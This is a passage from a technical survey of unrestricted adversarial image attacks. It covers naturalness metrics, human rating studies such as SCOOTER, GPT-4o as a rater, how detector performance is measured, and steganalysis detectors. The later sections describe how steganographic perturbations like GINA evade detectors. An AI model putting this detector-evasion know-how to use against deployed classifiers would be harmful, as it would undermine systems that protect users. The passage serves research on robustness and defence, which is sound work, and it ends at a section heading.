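Distance from the original is a poor test of whether images from unrestricted attacks look natural. It measures how much an image has changed, but a viewer without the original has to decide whether the picture could be an ordinary photograph. A wall that ColorFool has turned blue can look ordinary despite the large change, while a small green patch on someone's cheek immediately looks wrong.

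A tight limit on the distance between an altered image and its original gives some reason to expect faint changes. Unrestricted attacks have no such limit, and *How Real Is Real?* (2024) points out that their invisibility "can no longer be assumed", so researchers have to test it. They can ask people to rate single images, calculate a no-reference metric for each image, or compare the whole set of altered images with a set of real ones.

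### Formulas that need no original

The best-known no-reference metric is NIQE (Natural Image Quality Evaluator), which Anish Mittal, Rajiv Soundararajan and Alan Bovik published in 2013. It relies on a regularity in undamaged photographs. If a program subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides by the local contrast, the resulting values follow a fairly predictable bell-like curve. Noise, blur and compression all distort this curve. NIQE describes its shape in each patch of the image with 36 numbers, then compares their average $\nu_2$ and covariance $\Sigma_2$ with the average $\nu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$ from a collection of good photographs:

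$$\mathrm{NIQE} = \sqrt{(\nu_1 - \nu_2)^{\top} \left(\frac{\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu_1 - \nu_2)}.$$

A lower NIQE score means the image's statistics are more typical of natural images. The score is a reasonable check for grain but a poor one for many unrestricted attacks. The standard version works on a greyscale copy, so a purple dog can score as well as a brown one if its lightness is unchanged. NIQE also has no information about what dogs look like, so an extra leg with normal fur would hardly affect the score.

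Distribution metrics come from research on image generators, where there is often no original to compare with. The most common is the Fréchet distance. A program feeds every image through a trained network, which turns each one into a list of features. It then calculates the average list and the covariance matrix for the real images ($\mu_r$, $\Sigma_r$) and for the altered ones ($\mu_g$, $\Sigma_g$), and combines them:

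$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the averages differ, and the second grows when the features vary by different amounts or in different combinations. When the features come from the Inception classifier, the result is called the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID.

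A set of images can have a low Fréchet distance even if some of them are unconvincing, because the formula uses only averages and covariances. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If that feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 among real images, consider an altered set in which 19 images out of 20 are perfect and the twentieth is an obvious fake, off by 4, or two standard deviations. The mean moves by 0.2 and the standard deviation rises to 2.18, for a distance of about 0.07. The distance is also about 0.07 for a set in which every image is off by 0.27, an error nobody would notice. Errors can also cancel out, since images that are too red and images that are too blue may leave the average unchanged.

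### Two early rating studies

AdvCam is an attack that hides a large change in a natural-looking texture, such as stains on a road sign. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Adversarial Camouflage* by showing people one image at a time and asking whether it was "natural and realistic". They started with 150 photographs from five ImageNet categories and kept only the attacks that fooled the classifier, which left 122 AdvCam images, 132 with PGD noise of up to 16/255, and 101 with a conspicuous round patch called AdvPatch. On Mechanical Turk, 130 people made 1,953 choices. They judged AdvCam images natural 80.7% of the time, PGD images 77.3% and AdvPatch images 19.0%.

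Participants saw only these three kinds of adversarial image, so the 80.7% is hard to interpret without a clean-image baseline. In Liu and colleagues' test, people with no reference accepted about 76% of clean images across all the collections, but more than 94% of clean ImageNet photographs. If clean photographs would have scored 78% in the AdvCam study, its images looked as natural as real ones, whereas a clean score of 95% would mean that people noticed something odd in about one AdvCam image in seven. The glaring patches may also have made the other two kinds look more natural by comparison. Duan and colleagues describe AdvCam patterns printed on paper as highly stealthy, but the viewing test covered only digital images.

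*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) included a baseline. Workers sorted images into real and fake, and unperturbed images scored 74.7%. Adversarial images scored 74.3% when the attack altered the fine noise in the picture and 70.8% when it altered the style. In a separate test, three workers labeled what each adversarial image showed, and the majority was right for 99.2% of the images. The baseline images came from StyleGAN, an image generator, so the study shows that the attack made generated images only slightly less realistic, but it doesn't show that the results look like photographs.

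### Failing to find a difference does not show sameness

Duan and colleagues concluded that AdvCam images are as stealthy as PGD images, but their figures are too imprecise to establish this. They give a margin of 1.53 percentage points for each rate, which is about one standard error for some 650 choices. The difference of 3.4 points between the rates then has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 8 points, so AdvCam images might look no more natural than PGD images, or quite a lot more natural.

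In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the two kinds of image do not differ and look for evidence against that assumption. If they find none, the images may look alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Someone who wants to claim that an attack looks natural would therefore benefit from recruiting fewer people.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin within which they will treat two averages as practically equal. They then assume that the true difference lies outside it, and need evidence to reject that assumption. Let $d$ be the average rating of real images minus that of altered images, $\hat{d}$ the value in the study, $SE$ its standard error, and 0.2 the margin. The usual method, called two one-sided tests or TOST, calculates

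$$t_L = \frac{\hat{d} + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\hat{d} - 0.2}{SE}.$$

A large positive $t_L$ is evidence against altered images looking *more* real than clean ones by over 0.2 points, and a large negative $t_U$ is evidence against them looking *less* real by that much. Researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests give a p-value below the chosen threshold, usually 0.05. A small study will usually fail, as it should, because its standard error is too large to rule out differences of that size.

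### How Scooter collected its ratings

In *SCOOTER*, first released in July 2025, Dren Fazlija and colleagues applied this test to six unrestricted attacks. Their definition of "imperceptible" corresponds to natural-looking. The average human rating of altered images must be within a tolerance of the average for real images from the same source. Using the same source matters because ImageNet photographs are old and often badly lit, so an altered image needs to look only as real as they do, even if it looks worse than a modern photograph.

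Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and screened them in several steps:

- Participants had to declare that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind, then pass all five items of a colour-vision test.
- They read an explanation of what counts as modified, with examples, and had to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited these images by hand to avoid training people to spot a particular attack.
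- Six of the 106 images in the main task were attention checks. Three were badly damaged, and three had a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

According to the recruitment counts in the first version of *SCOOTER*, 104 people in total failed the colour test, 117 failed the comprehension test and 25 failed the attention checks. Many of those who failed the colour test never chose "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind. The remaining 346 people are likely to be more attentive than an average viewer.

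Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, one at a time and in random order. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). This produced 17,300 ratings of real images and 17,300 of altered ones. Participants received about £9 an hour for a session of roughly 18 minutes.

The real images came from a pool of 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that the target classifier labelled correctly with high confidence and that showed a single object. They inspected the images by hand to remove filters, watermarks, borders and other signs of editing. The target classifier was a ResNet-50, a common type, hardened against L∞ changes of up to 4/255.

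### What people made of the six attacks

The first three attacks in the table change colours. The other three use diffusion models.

| Attack | Typical visible effect | Attack success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Greyish tint | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Patches of odd colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Strong colour across the picture | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
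| DiffAttack | Over-smooth textures, damaged lettering | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Sharpened edges, warped background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | A new picture loosely like the original | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

*The columns for altered and real images give average ratings. Between 50 and 74 people rated each attack.*

None of the attacks came close to the ±0.2 margin. AdvPP did best, with an average of −0.52, about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified". The same participants gave real photographs an average of 0.59, so the gap was 1.11 points, more than five times the margin.

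For AdvPP, the test against altered images looking *more* real gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-23}$, which rules that possibility out. The test against altered images looking *less* real gave p = 1.000. This is strong evidence that they did look less real, although in an ordinary significance test the same p-value would mean that the study found no evidence of a difference. This test assumes a gap of at least 0.2 and looks for evidence that the true gap is smaller. The observed gap was 1.11, and if the true gap were exactly 0.2, almost every repetition of the study would produce a smaller one. Swapping the two hypotheses turns a p-value of $p$ into $1 - p$, so the same data give a p-value near zero against the claim that the gap is 0.2 or less.

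The published figures allow a rough check. A p-value of $2 \times 10^{-23}$ requires $t_L$ to be about 10 or higher, which implies a standard error of at most about 0.13. The observed gap is then about seven standard errors above the margin. Fazlija and colleagues infer a real difference from the fact that all six tests "failed to reach significance", which is slightly misleading. The evidence for a difference is that the p-values are so close to 1. A p-value of 0.3 would also have failed to reach significance, but it would have left open whether there was a real difference.

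The real images came from the same pool in every study. Their average rating was around 0.9 to 1.0 in four studies, but 0.59 in the AdvPP study and 0.72 in the ACA study. Participants in these two studies also spent more than 8 seconds per image, compared with about 6 in the others. When the altered images are harder to spot, people become less sure about the real ones too. The average for altered images is therefore not enough to compare two attacks. SemAdv images got a slightly higher average than ACA images, but the gap to real images was smaller for ACA.

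Fazlija and colleagues conclude that people can "easily distinguish" real images from altered ones. That conclusion fits NCF well but is too strong for AdvPP. Across all six studies, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 for altered images and 1.3 for real ones. If the spread was similar for AdvPP, a randomly chosen real image would be rated higher than a randomly chosen AdvPP image only about three times in four. So although AdvPP images were clearly rated lower on average, many of them probably passed as real.

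AdvPP also succeeded on only 8% of the photographs, while NCF succeeded on 92%. In a revised version of the paper, Fazlija and colleagues added GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that can be prepared without access to the target classifier. Fifty more people rated its images −0.52 on average and real images 0.49. This gap was slightly smaller than the one for AdvPP, but the attack worked on only 3.6% of photographs. Its p-value for the second test was 0.99985, so its images did not look natural on average either.

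### Where the margin of 0.2 comes from

A gap of 0.2 would arise if one rating in ten moved from "probably real" to "probably modified". Fazlija and colleagues based this margin on how much the average rating of real images varied between random groups of participants, not on how much suspicion would matter in practice. They drew groups of 50 from each of their first three studies, 50 million times per study. The widest range of averages was from 0.75 to 1.11, or just under 0.2 on either side of the overall average.

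This method makes the margin look more precise than it is. The first three studies had only 61 to 74 participants each, so any two groups of 50 share most of their members and differ less from each other than two newly recruited groups would. The range also depends on the number of draws, because more draws tend to produce more extreme groups. The choice of margin hardly affects the conclusion here, since even a margin of 1 point would not have made AdvPP equivalent to real photographs. It will matter more for a future attack with a gap of 0.15 or 0.3, and researchers would then need a practical argument for where to set the margin.

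### NCF's good Fréchet distance and bad ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also calculated distribution metrics for the six sets, using features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. The table below lists the attacks from lowest to highest human rating.

| Attack | Images in the set | Human rating | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | −1.69 | 147 | 0.067 |
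| cAdv | 914 | −1.67 | 548 | 0.074 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | −1.39 | 696 | 0.408 |
| ACA | 1,270 | −1.16 | 793 | 0.235 |
| SemAdv | 421 | −1.06 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| AdvPP | 241 | −0.52 | 1,865 | 0.049 |

*Lower distances are supposed to mean more realistic sets. Set sizes are approximate, calculated from the success rates.*

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to the human ratings. NCF had by far the best distance but the worst rating, while AdvPP had the worst distance and the best rating. The Fréchet distance alone would therefore make NCF, the most conspicuous attack, appear the most realistic.

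Part of the reversal probably comes from the size of the sets. A set of 241 images gives a poor estimate of a large covariance matrix, and this error tends to raise the Fréchet distance. The mix of subjects also matters. NCF fooled the classifier on nearly every photograph, so its set shows almost the same animals and objects as the real one, while AdvPP's set covers less than a tenth of them. Comparing 241 untouched photographs with the full pool would show how much of the 1,865 is unrelated to the attack.

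The kernel distance, another way of comparing two sets of features, supports this explanation. As usually calculated, it gives the same answer on average for small and large sets, and it ranks SemAdv first and AdvPP second for realism. People also rated these two attacks highest, but in the opposite order. However, the kernel distance puts NCF third, ahead of ACA and DiffAttack, so it can't reliably replace human ratings.

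Set size doesn't explain why conspicuous recolouring barely affected the score, but the features may, because networks such as DINOv2 learn to give similar features to differently coloured versions of the same picture. Another metric, precision, is the share of altered images whose features fall close to those of some real image. It was 99.9% for NCF and at least 95.8% for every attack. The real set contains the original of each altered image, so an NCF image with the right object and absurd colours can count as realistic because it is close to its own original. Precision may therefore still depend partly on the originals, which distribution metrics are meant to avoid.

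### GPT-4o as a rater

A full Scooter study of one attack costs about £215. Fazlija and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts both text and images, could do a preliminary check for under $5. They gave it much the same instructions as the human participants and asked it to rate each image separately from −2 to +2. They counted a positive rating as correct for a real image and a negative rating as correct for an altered image.

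| Images | GPT-4o's average rating | Correct | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 96% | 0.59 to 1.03 |
| NCF | −1.50 | 95% | −1.69 |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90% | −1.67 |
| SemAdv | −0.91 | 89% | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 89% | −1.39 |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61% | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29% | −0.52 |

GPT-4o ranked the attacks in an order much closer to the human ranking than the Fréchet distance did. It worked well on images that people found obvious but failed on those they found hardest, where a researcher most needs a second opinion. On average, it rated AdvPP images as leaning towards real, while people rated them as leaning towards modified. A low rating from GPT-4o is therefore a useful warning that an attack looks unnatural, but a high rating is weak evidence that the attack will convince people.

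The 29% also depends on the cut-off at zero. GPT-4o rated real photographs 1.31 points higher than AdvPP images, a larger gap than the 1.11 points for humans. Its ratings of real photographs were very confident, so treating anything below +2 as suspicious might catch more AdvPP images but also cause more false alarms.

These results apply to one model and one set of instructions, and newer models may behave differently. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images with the human and GPT-4o ratings, so others can repeat the comparison with a current model. Anyone doing so would need to consider whether that model had been trained on the images, since they are public.

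### Conditions that may have widened the gap

Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colour changes in their images were stronger than in the examples from the original papers. They suggest that the hardened classifier may have forced the attacks to make larger changes, and that the original papers may have picked flattering examples. Their results are therefore a fair test of attacks on a hardened classifier, but may underestimate how natural the images look when the same attacks target an ordinary one.

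To address this, they checked whether an image's naturalness rating was related to how many of four other, unhardened classifiers it fooled. The rank correlations were all between −0.16 and 0.08, so they concluded that the human ratings do not depend on the choice of target. This check is inconclusive because it reuses the images made for the hardened target. Attacking an unhardened classifier from the start might produce fainter changes, and measuring how people respond to those would require new images and ratings.

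Participants were also unusually alert to edits. The advertisement asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", half of the images in the main task were altered, and correct answers earned a better place on a leaderboard. People checking photographs for another purpose would probably flag fewer of them. The instructions also told participants to rate greyscale pictures and images with social media filters as modified. Such pictures are common and can look natural, so the ratings measure whether participants suspected editing, which is a stricter test than whether an image looks natural.

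Image size may have helped participants spot some attacks. The real photographs mostly kept their original dimensions, while DiffAttack worked at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 by 256. If the website did not hide this difference, participants could have learned to associate square or slightly soft pictures with editing. Shrinking the real photographs in the same way would remove this clue.

The participants had a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, so the averages apply less precisely to other groups. This matters less than the hardened target or the instructions. Ratings varied somewhat with age, but the gap between real and altered images persisted in every age group, and men and women gave similar ratings. Relaxing the screening also had little effect. In the cAdv study, when Fazlija and colleagues included seven people who had got only four of the six practice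 pairs right, the average rating for altered images moved from −1.67 to −1.65.

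## What it means for a detector to miss an adversarial image

A detector calculates a score $s$ for each image and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold $t$. If a higher score means more suspicious, the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ are

$$H(t) = P\big(s(\hat{x}) \geq t\big), \qquad F(t) = P\big(s(x) \geq t\big),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a random adversarial image and $x$ is a random clean one. The detector misses an adversarial image that scores below $t$. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also flags more clean images. Saying that an attack "evades detection" therefore means little without the detector, the threshold and the false-alarm rate. The "undetectability" that Shamsabadi and colleagues reported for ColorFool is $1 - H$, so it has to be read together with $F$.

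The hit rate also depends on which images are counted. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) tested eight detectors in their review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, and calculated the hit rate only over images that fooled the classifier. This excludes failed attempts, which do no harm if a detector misses them.

### What detectors examine

Many detectors examine the classifier's internal features, which are the lists of numbers that its layers produce on the way to a label. They rely on the assumption that an image mislabelled "dog" will not have the features of a typical dog picture. The Mahalanobis detector, which *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists among the existing methods, uses the average features $\mu_c$ of the clean training images in each class $c$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It measures how far the features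 $\phi(x)$ of a new image lie from the nearest average:

$$M(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. Another method, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), compares the distances from an image's features to those of its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the neighbours spread out in. Adversarial images tend to have neighbours in more directions. KD+BU combines the density of clean images around the features with a measure of uncertainty, obtained by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking how much its answer varies.

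A second family of detectors compares the classifier's predictions before and after simple processing. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture, then runs the classifier again. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of being a horse and 10% of being a dog, and gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. The probabilities differ by 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 out of a possible 2, which is a strong sign that the first answer depended on fine detail. MagNet also processes the image, using a network trained to reproduce clean pictures, but the version in the review scores the error in the reproduced pixels.

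Other detectors ignore the classifier and look for unusual noise or frequencies in the image itself. The natural scene statistics (NSS) detector uses the same regularity as NIQE, the no-reference quality metric, and learns how attacks distort it. (The next section discusses a spectral detector from Panebianco and colleagues.)

Query-history detectors record each user's submissions and look for long runs of nearly identical images, which are suspicious even if each image would pass on its own. Many black-box attacks produce such runs because they refine a picture over hundreds or thousands of queries, though someone uploading a burst of holiday photographs may produce a similar pattern. If the attacker prepares the image on a substitute classifier and submits it once, there is no run to detect. The hit rate of these detectors is measured over whole attacks, so it isn't comparable with a hit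 rate for single images.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also distinguish detectors trained on adversarial images from those trained only on clean ones. The first kind may recognise only the attacks in its training set. The detector in *NCCR* (2025) did well on images from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels heavily, only when it had been trained on JSMA images. Several papers now test for this. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a detector on images from PGD alone and tests it on images from four other attacks as well.

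### ROC curves and AUC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the hit rate at every false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A detector that guesses gives the diagonal line $H = F$, and a perfect one reaches 100% hits with no false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two adversarial images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, and the adversarial image scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is about 0.83.

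AUC does not depend on the threshold, and in that respect it resembles d′, the measure of how well viewers tell two kinds of image apart. But it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that nobody would accept in practice. Two detectors with the same AUC can therefore differ completely in use:

- With the first detector, 90% of adversarial images score above every clean image, and the other 10% score just like clean ones. The AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
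- With the second, the most unusual 5% of clean images score above every adversarial image, and all other clean images score below. The AUC is again 0.95.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detector catches about 90% of adversarial images and the second catches none. Reporting the hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate shows this difference.

Papers report detector performance in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives AUCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for a detector on four attacks. These are good scores, but they don't determine how many adversarial images the detector would catch at a 1% false alarm rate. *GraphRectify* (2026) reports accuracy at a fixed threshold alongside AUC. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold on clean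 images with a target of 2% false alarms, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses 5%. Tramèr (2021) had already complained in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detectors lacked the strong guidelines and benchmarks available for classifiers.

### Eight detectors on the same attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues' review compares eight detectors on the same tests. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not know that a detector existed. Each cell in the table below gives the hit rate and then the false-alarm rate, averaged over 17 to 19 attack settings.

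| Detector | What it examines | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Tiny-ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | Internal features | 53.0% / 2.3% | 46.3% / 3.9% | 30.6% / 1.9% |
| LID | Internal features | 76.1% / 1.2% | 67.1% / 10.0% | 45.9% / 8.1% |
| DNR | Internal features | 67.2% / 10.0% | 27.2% / 10.0% | not tested |
| SFAD | Internal features | 90.0% / 10.8% | 51.7% / 10.9% | 35.5% / 16.4% |
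| NIC | Internal features | 99.8% / 10.1% | 78.7% / 10.1% | 100% / 10.1% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in prediction | 94.6% / 5.3% | 43.9% / 5.1% | 28.6% / 5.3% |
| MagNet | Error after processing | 78.7% / 0.2% | 10.1% / 0.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| NSS | Noise statistics | 77.2% / 0% | 47.9% / 6.6% | 44.8% / 21.9% |

*Tiny-ImageNet contains pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.*

Most detectors did much worse on photographs than on digits, so a good result on MNIST is weak evidence that a detector will work on photographs. Feature squeezing's detection rate fell from 94.6% to 28.6% at about the same false-alarm rate. NIC, which learns how activity in one layer of the network normally relates to activity in the next, is the exception. It caught every attack on Tiny-ImageNet, including rotations and attacks that change very few pixels. This result is unusual enough that the test would be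 worth repeating on new pictures.

Hit rates alone are not enough to rank the detectors, because their false-alarm rates range from 0% to 21.9%. On CIFAR-10, DNR caught more adversarial images than MagNet but raised thirteen times as many false alarms. The review also put MagNet at a disadvantage by leaving out a second program that its designers had paired with the detector to correct images.

Averages also hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 78.2% of JSMA images but only 0.2% of images from PGD with an L∞ limit of 16/255. PGD variants make up a large share of the attack list, so a different mix of attacks could change the averages considerably.

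### One hundred adversarial images in a million

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but attacks are probably much rarer in most real uses. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, the detector would catch 90 of the adversarial images, miss 10, and wrongly flag about 10,000 clean images.

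| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All images | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged images are adversarial, or about one in 112. If $\pi$ is the share of adversarial images in the stream, the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

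The detector is still informative, because a flag raises the chance that an image is adversarial from one in 10,000 to one in 112, and no flag lowers it to about one in 99,000. But 99% of flagged images are not adversarial, so a flag is not proof of an attack.

Precision can be much higher on a balanced test set than in use. A detector that catches 90% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones has a precision of 97.8% when half the images are adversarial, but its precision would be about 0.4% in the stream above. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* reports precision on a balanced set, which allows a fair comparison between methods but does not predict what share of flags would be correct in use.

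For half the flags to be correct at a 90% hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean image in 11,000. A test set of 10,000 clean images would produce about one false alarm on average and could easily produce none, so measuring a rate this low requires a much larger set.

How to weigh misses against false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Here the detector catches 90 attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth using if one missed attack does more harm than about 111 false alarms. That is more likely when a flag only triggers a second automatic check than when it locks a customer's account. A second detector with the same rates, run only on flagged images, would leave 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones if its errors were independent of the first detector's. The errors may not be independent, since a grainy or unusual clean photograph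 could trigger both detectors.

### Missed by one detector, caught by another

Feature squeezing caught only 0.2% of the PGD images, but LID caught 99.2% of images from the same attack, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The images had clear statistical traces, but not in the property that feature squeezing measures. Feature squeezing flagged them even less often than clean images, of which it flagged 5.1%, probably because the attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that light smoothing didn't change the predicted class.

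A stronger claim is that clean and adversarial images are *statistically indistinguishable*, which means that no detector of any kind could separate them. This claim concerns two sources of images, since a single image has no distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean images and $Q$ the distribution of images that a particular attack produces. A detector flags some set $A$ of all possible images, so its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and its hit rate is $Q(A)$. With equal numbers of both kinds, its error rate is

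$$\frac{1}{2}P(A) + \frac{1}{2}\big(1 - Q(A)\big) = \frac{1 - \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big)}{2}.$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap that any choice of $A$ can give:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big).$$

The best possible detector therefore has an error rate of $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$. If the two distributions are identical, TV is 0 and even the best detector is wrong half the time. If they do not overlap, TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists.

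Under this formula, a detector's success is stronger evidence about TV than its failure. LID's gap of almost 99 percentage points means that TV is at least about 0.99 for that attack, so the best possible detector would be wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. Feature squeezing's failure puts no upper limit on TV, because another detector might do better. Researchers can't calculate TV directly either, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural photographs. An experiment can therefore support the claim that the tested detectors missed an attack, but not that no detector could catch it.

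The formula also assumes equal numbers of adversarial and clean images. In the stream of a million images, a program that flags nothing is wrong only on the 100 adversarial images, while the detector with 90% hits is wrong on 10,009 images. The program has the lower error rate even though it detects no adversarial images.

### Traces that nobody can see

Steganography hides messages in ordinary-looking files. A simple version stores a message in the last binary digit of each pixel value, which changes no value by more than 1 out of 255. People will not see the difference, but a program may detect it, because the changes can disturb the normal relationship between neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Steganalysis is the detection of such hidden messages. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) proposed using its methods to detect adversarial images, which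 also contain many small changes to pixel values.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that ran the viewing tests in *Hide and Seek*, tried this on ImageNet photographs in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*. Their simpler method, SPAM, uses the differences between neighbouring pixels. Four pixels in a clear sky might have the values 120, 120, 121 and 121, with differences of 0, −1 and 0. If an attack moves each value by 2, up and down in turn, the values become 122, 118, 123 and 119, with differences of 4, −5 and 4. The sky still looks smooth, but such large alternating differences are rare in an unaltered photograph of sky.

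SPAM estimates how likely each difference between neighbouring pixels is, given the two differences before it. It uses differences from −3 to 3, so three successive differences have $7^3 = 343$ possible combinations. One set of 343 numbers covers horizontal and vertical neighbours and another covers diagonal ones, giving 686 numbers per image. A trained program uses these to classify the image as clean or not. A larger method called SRM produces 34,671 numbers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues made an enhanced version, ESRM, which gives more weight to the pixels an attack is most likely to change.

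They altered 40,000 photographs with each attack and tested the detectors on 10,000 of them.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM | ESRM | Detector using internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% | 82.6% / 16.6% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% | 60.1% / 41.6% |
| CW | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% | 51.9% / 46.7% |

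*Hit rate and false-alarm rate.*

Laidlaw and colleagues' participants rarely noticed L∞ changes of up to 2/255, but ESRM caught 98.1% of FGSM images at that limit. In *Hide and Seek*, CW images were the hardest for people to spot beside the originals, yet ESRM caught 93.4% of CW images. The studies used different classifiers and settings, but together they are good evidence that a change can be nearly invisible and still leave clear traces.

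These results come from favourable conditions. Each detector was trained and tested on the same attack, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work very well on images as small as those in CIFAR-10. They suggest running a series of detectors, one for each well-known attack, but each detector would add to the false alarms.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, set a harder test by training their detectors only on FGSM images, then testing them on four attacks against EfficientNet, a more recent classifier. They also made sure the altered images could be saved as ordinary image files. Many attack programs produce fractional pixel values, which an 8-bit file can't store, and rounding them can destroy the attack. A detector that works on the unrounded values may be using traces that an 8-bit file wouldn't contain.

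At a 5% false-alarm rate, SRNet, a neural network for steganalysis, caught between 93.3% and 94.8% of the images from each attack. SRM caught only 65% to 80%, and Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier team's results with it. They suggest that finer attacks or the rounding may explain the difference in results. The PGD and CW images were only about a third as far from their originals in L2 pixel distance as the FGSM images, but SRNet caught them just as often.

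### When the attacker borrows from steganography

Bonnet and colleagues then took the attacker's role and used steganographic methods to shape the PGD perturbation. These methods favour changes where they are statistically hard to detect, such as in busy texture. The strongest, GINA, also coordinates changes between neighbouring pixels and colour channels. They tested GINA in two settings, the second of which allows more freedom in choosing each pixel value.

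| Perturbation | L2 distance (0-to-255 scale) | Caught by SCRMQ1 | Caught by SRNet | Fools both the classifier and SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with ordinary rounding | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| GINA, less freedom | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% | 49% |
| GINA, more freedom | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% | 70% |

*SCRMQ1 is a colour version of SRM. The last column multiplies the attack success rate by the share that SRNet missed. Bonnet and colleagues' text gives 69.9% for the setting with less freedom, but their own figures produce that number for the other one.*

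The perturbation became harder to detect as it grew. SRNet's hit rate fell from 93.3% to 20.7% as the L2 distance nearly tripled. The changes were still small, with a typical size of about 0.6 levels per pixel value at an L2 distance of 232. Bonnet and colleagues call them imperceptible, but they support this with example pictures rather than a test with human viewers.

SCRMQ1 flagged about 5% of both GINA and clean images, so it did no better than chance. If it had been the only detector in the study, the two sets would have seemed indistinguishable. But SRNet detected 20.7% of the GINA images at the same false-alarm rate, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets must be at least about 0.16. The phrase "statistically undetectable" in Bonnet and colleagues' abstract is therefore too strong. Their detectors were also not trained on GINA images, and they leave retraining to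 future work.

The result also weakens the argument by Liu, Zhang and colleagues that an attacker could not directly target their detector because it is not a neural network. SCRMQ1 is not a neural network either, and its hit rate collapsed without an attack on the detector itself.

### Why scores against unaware attacks say so little

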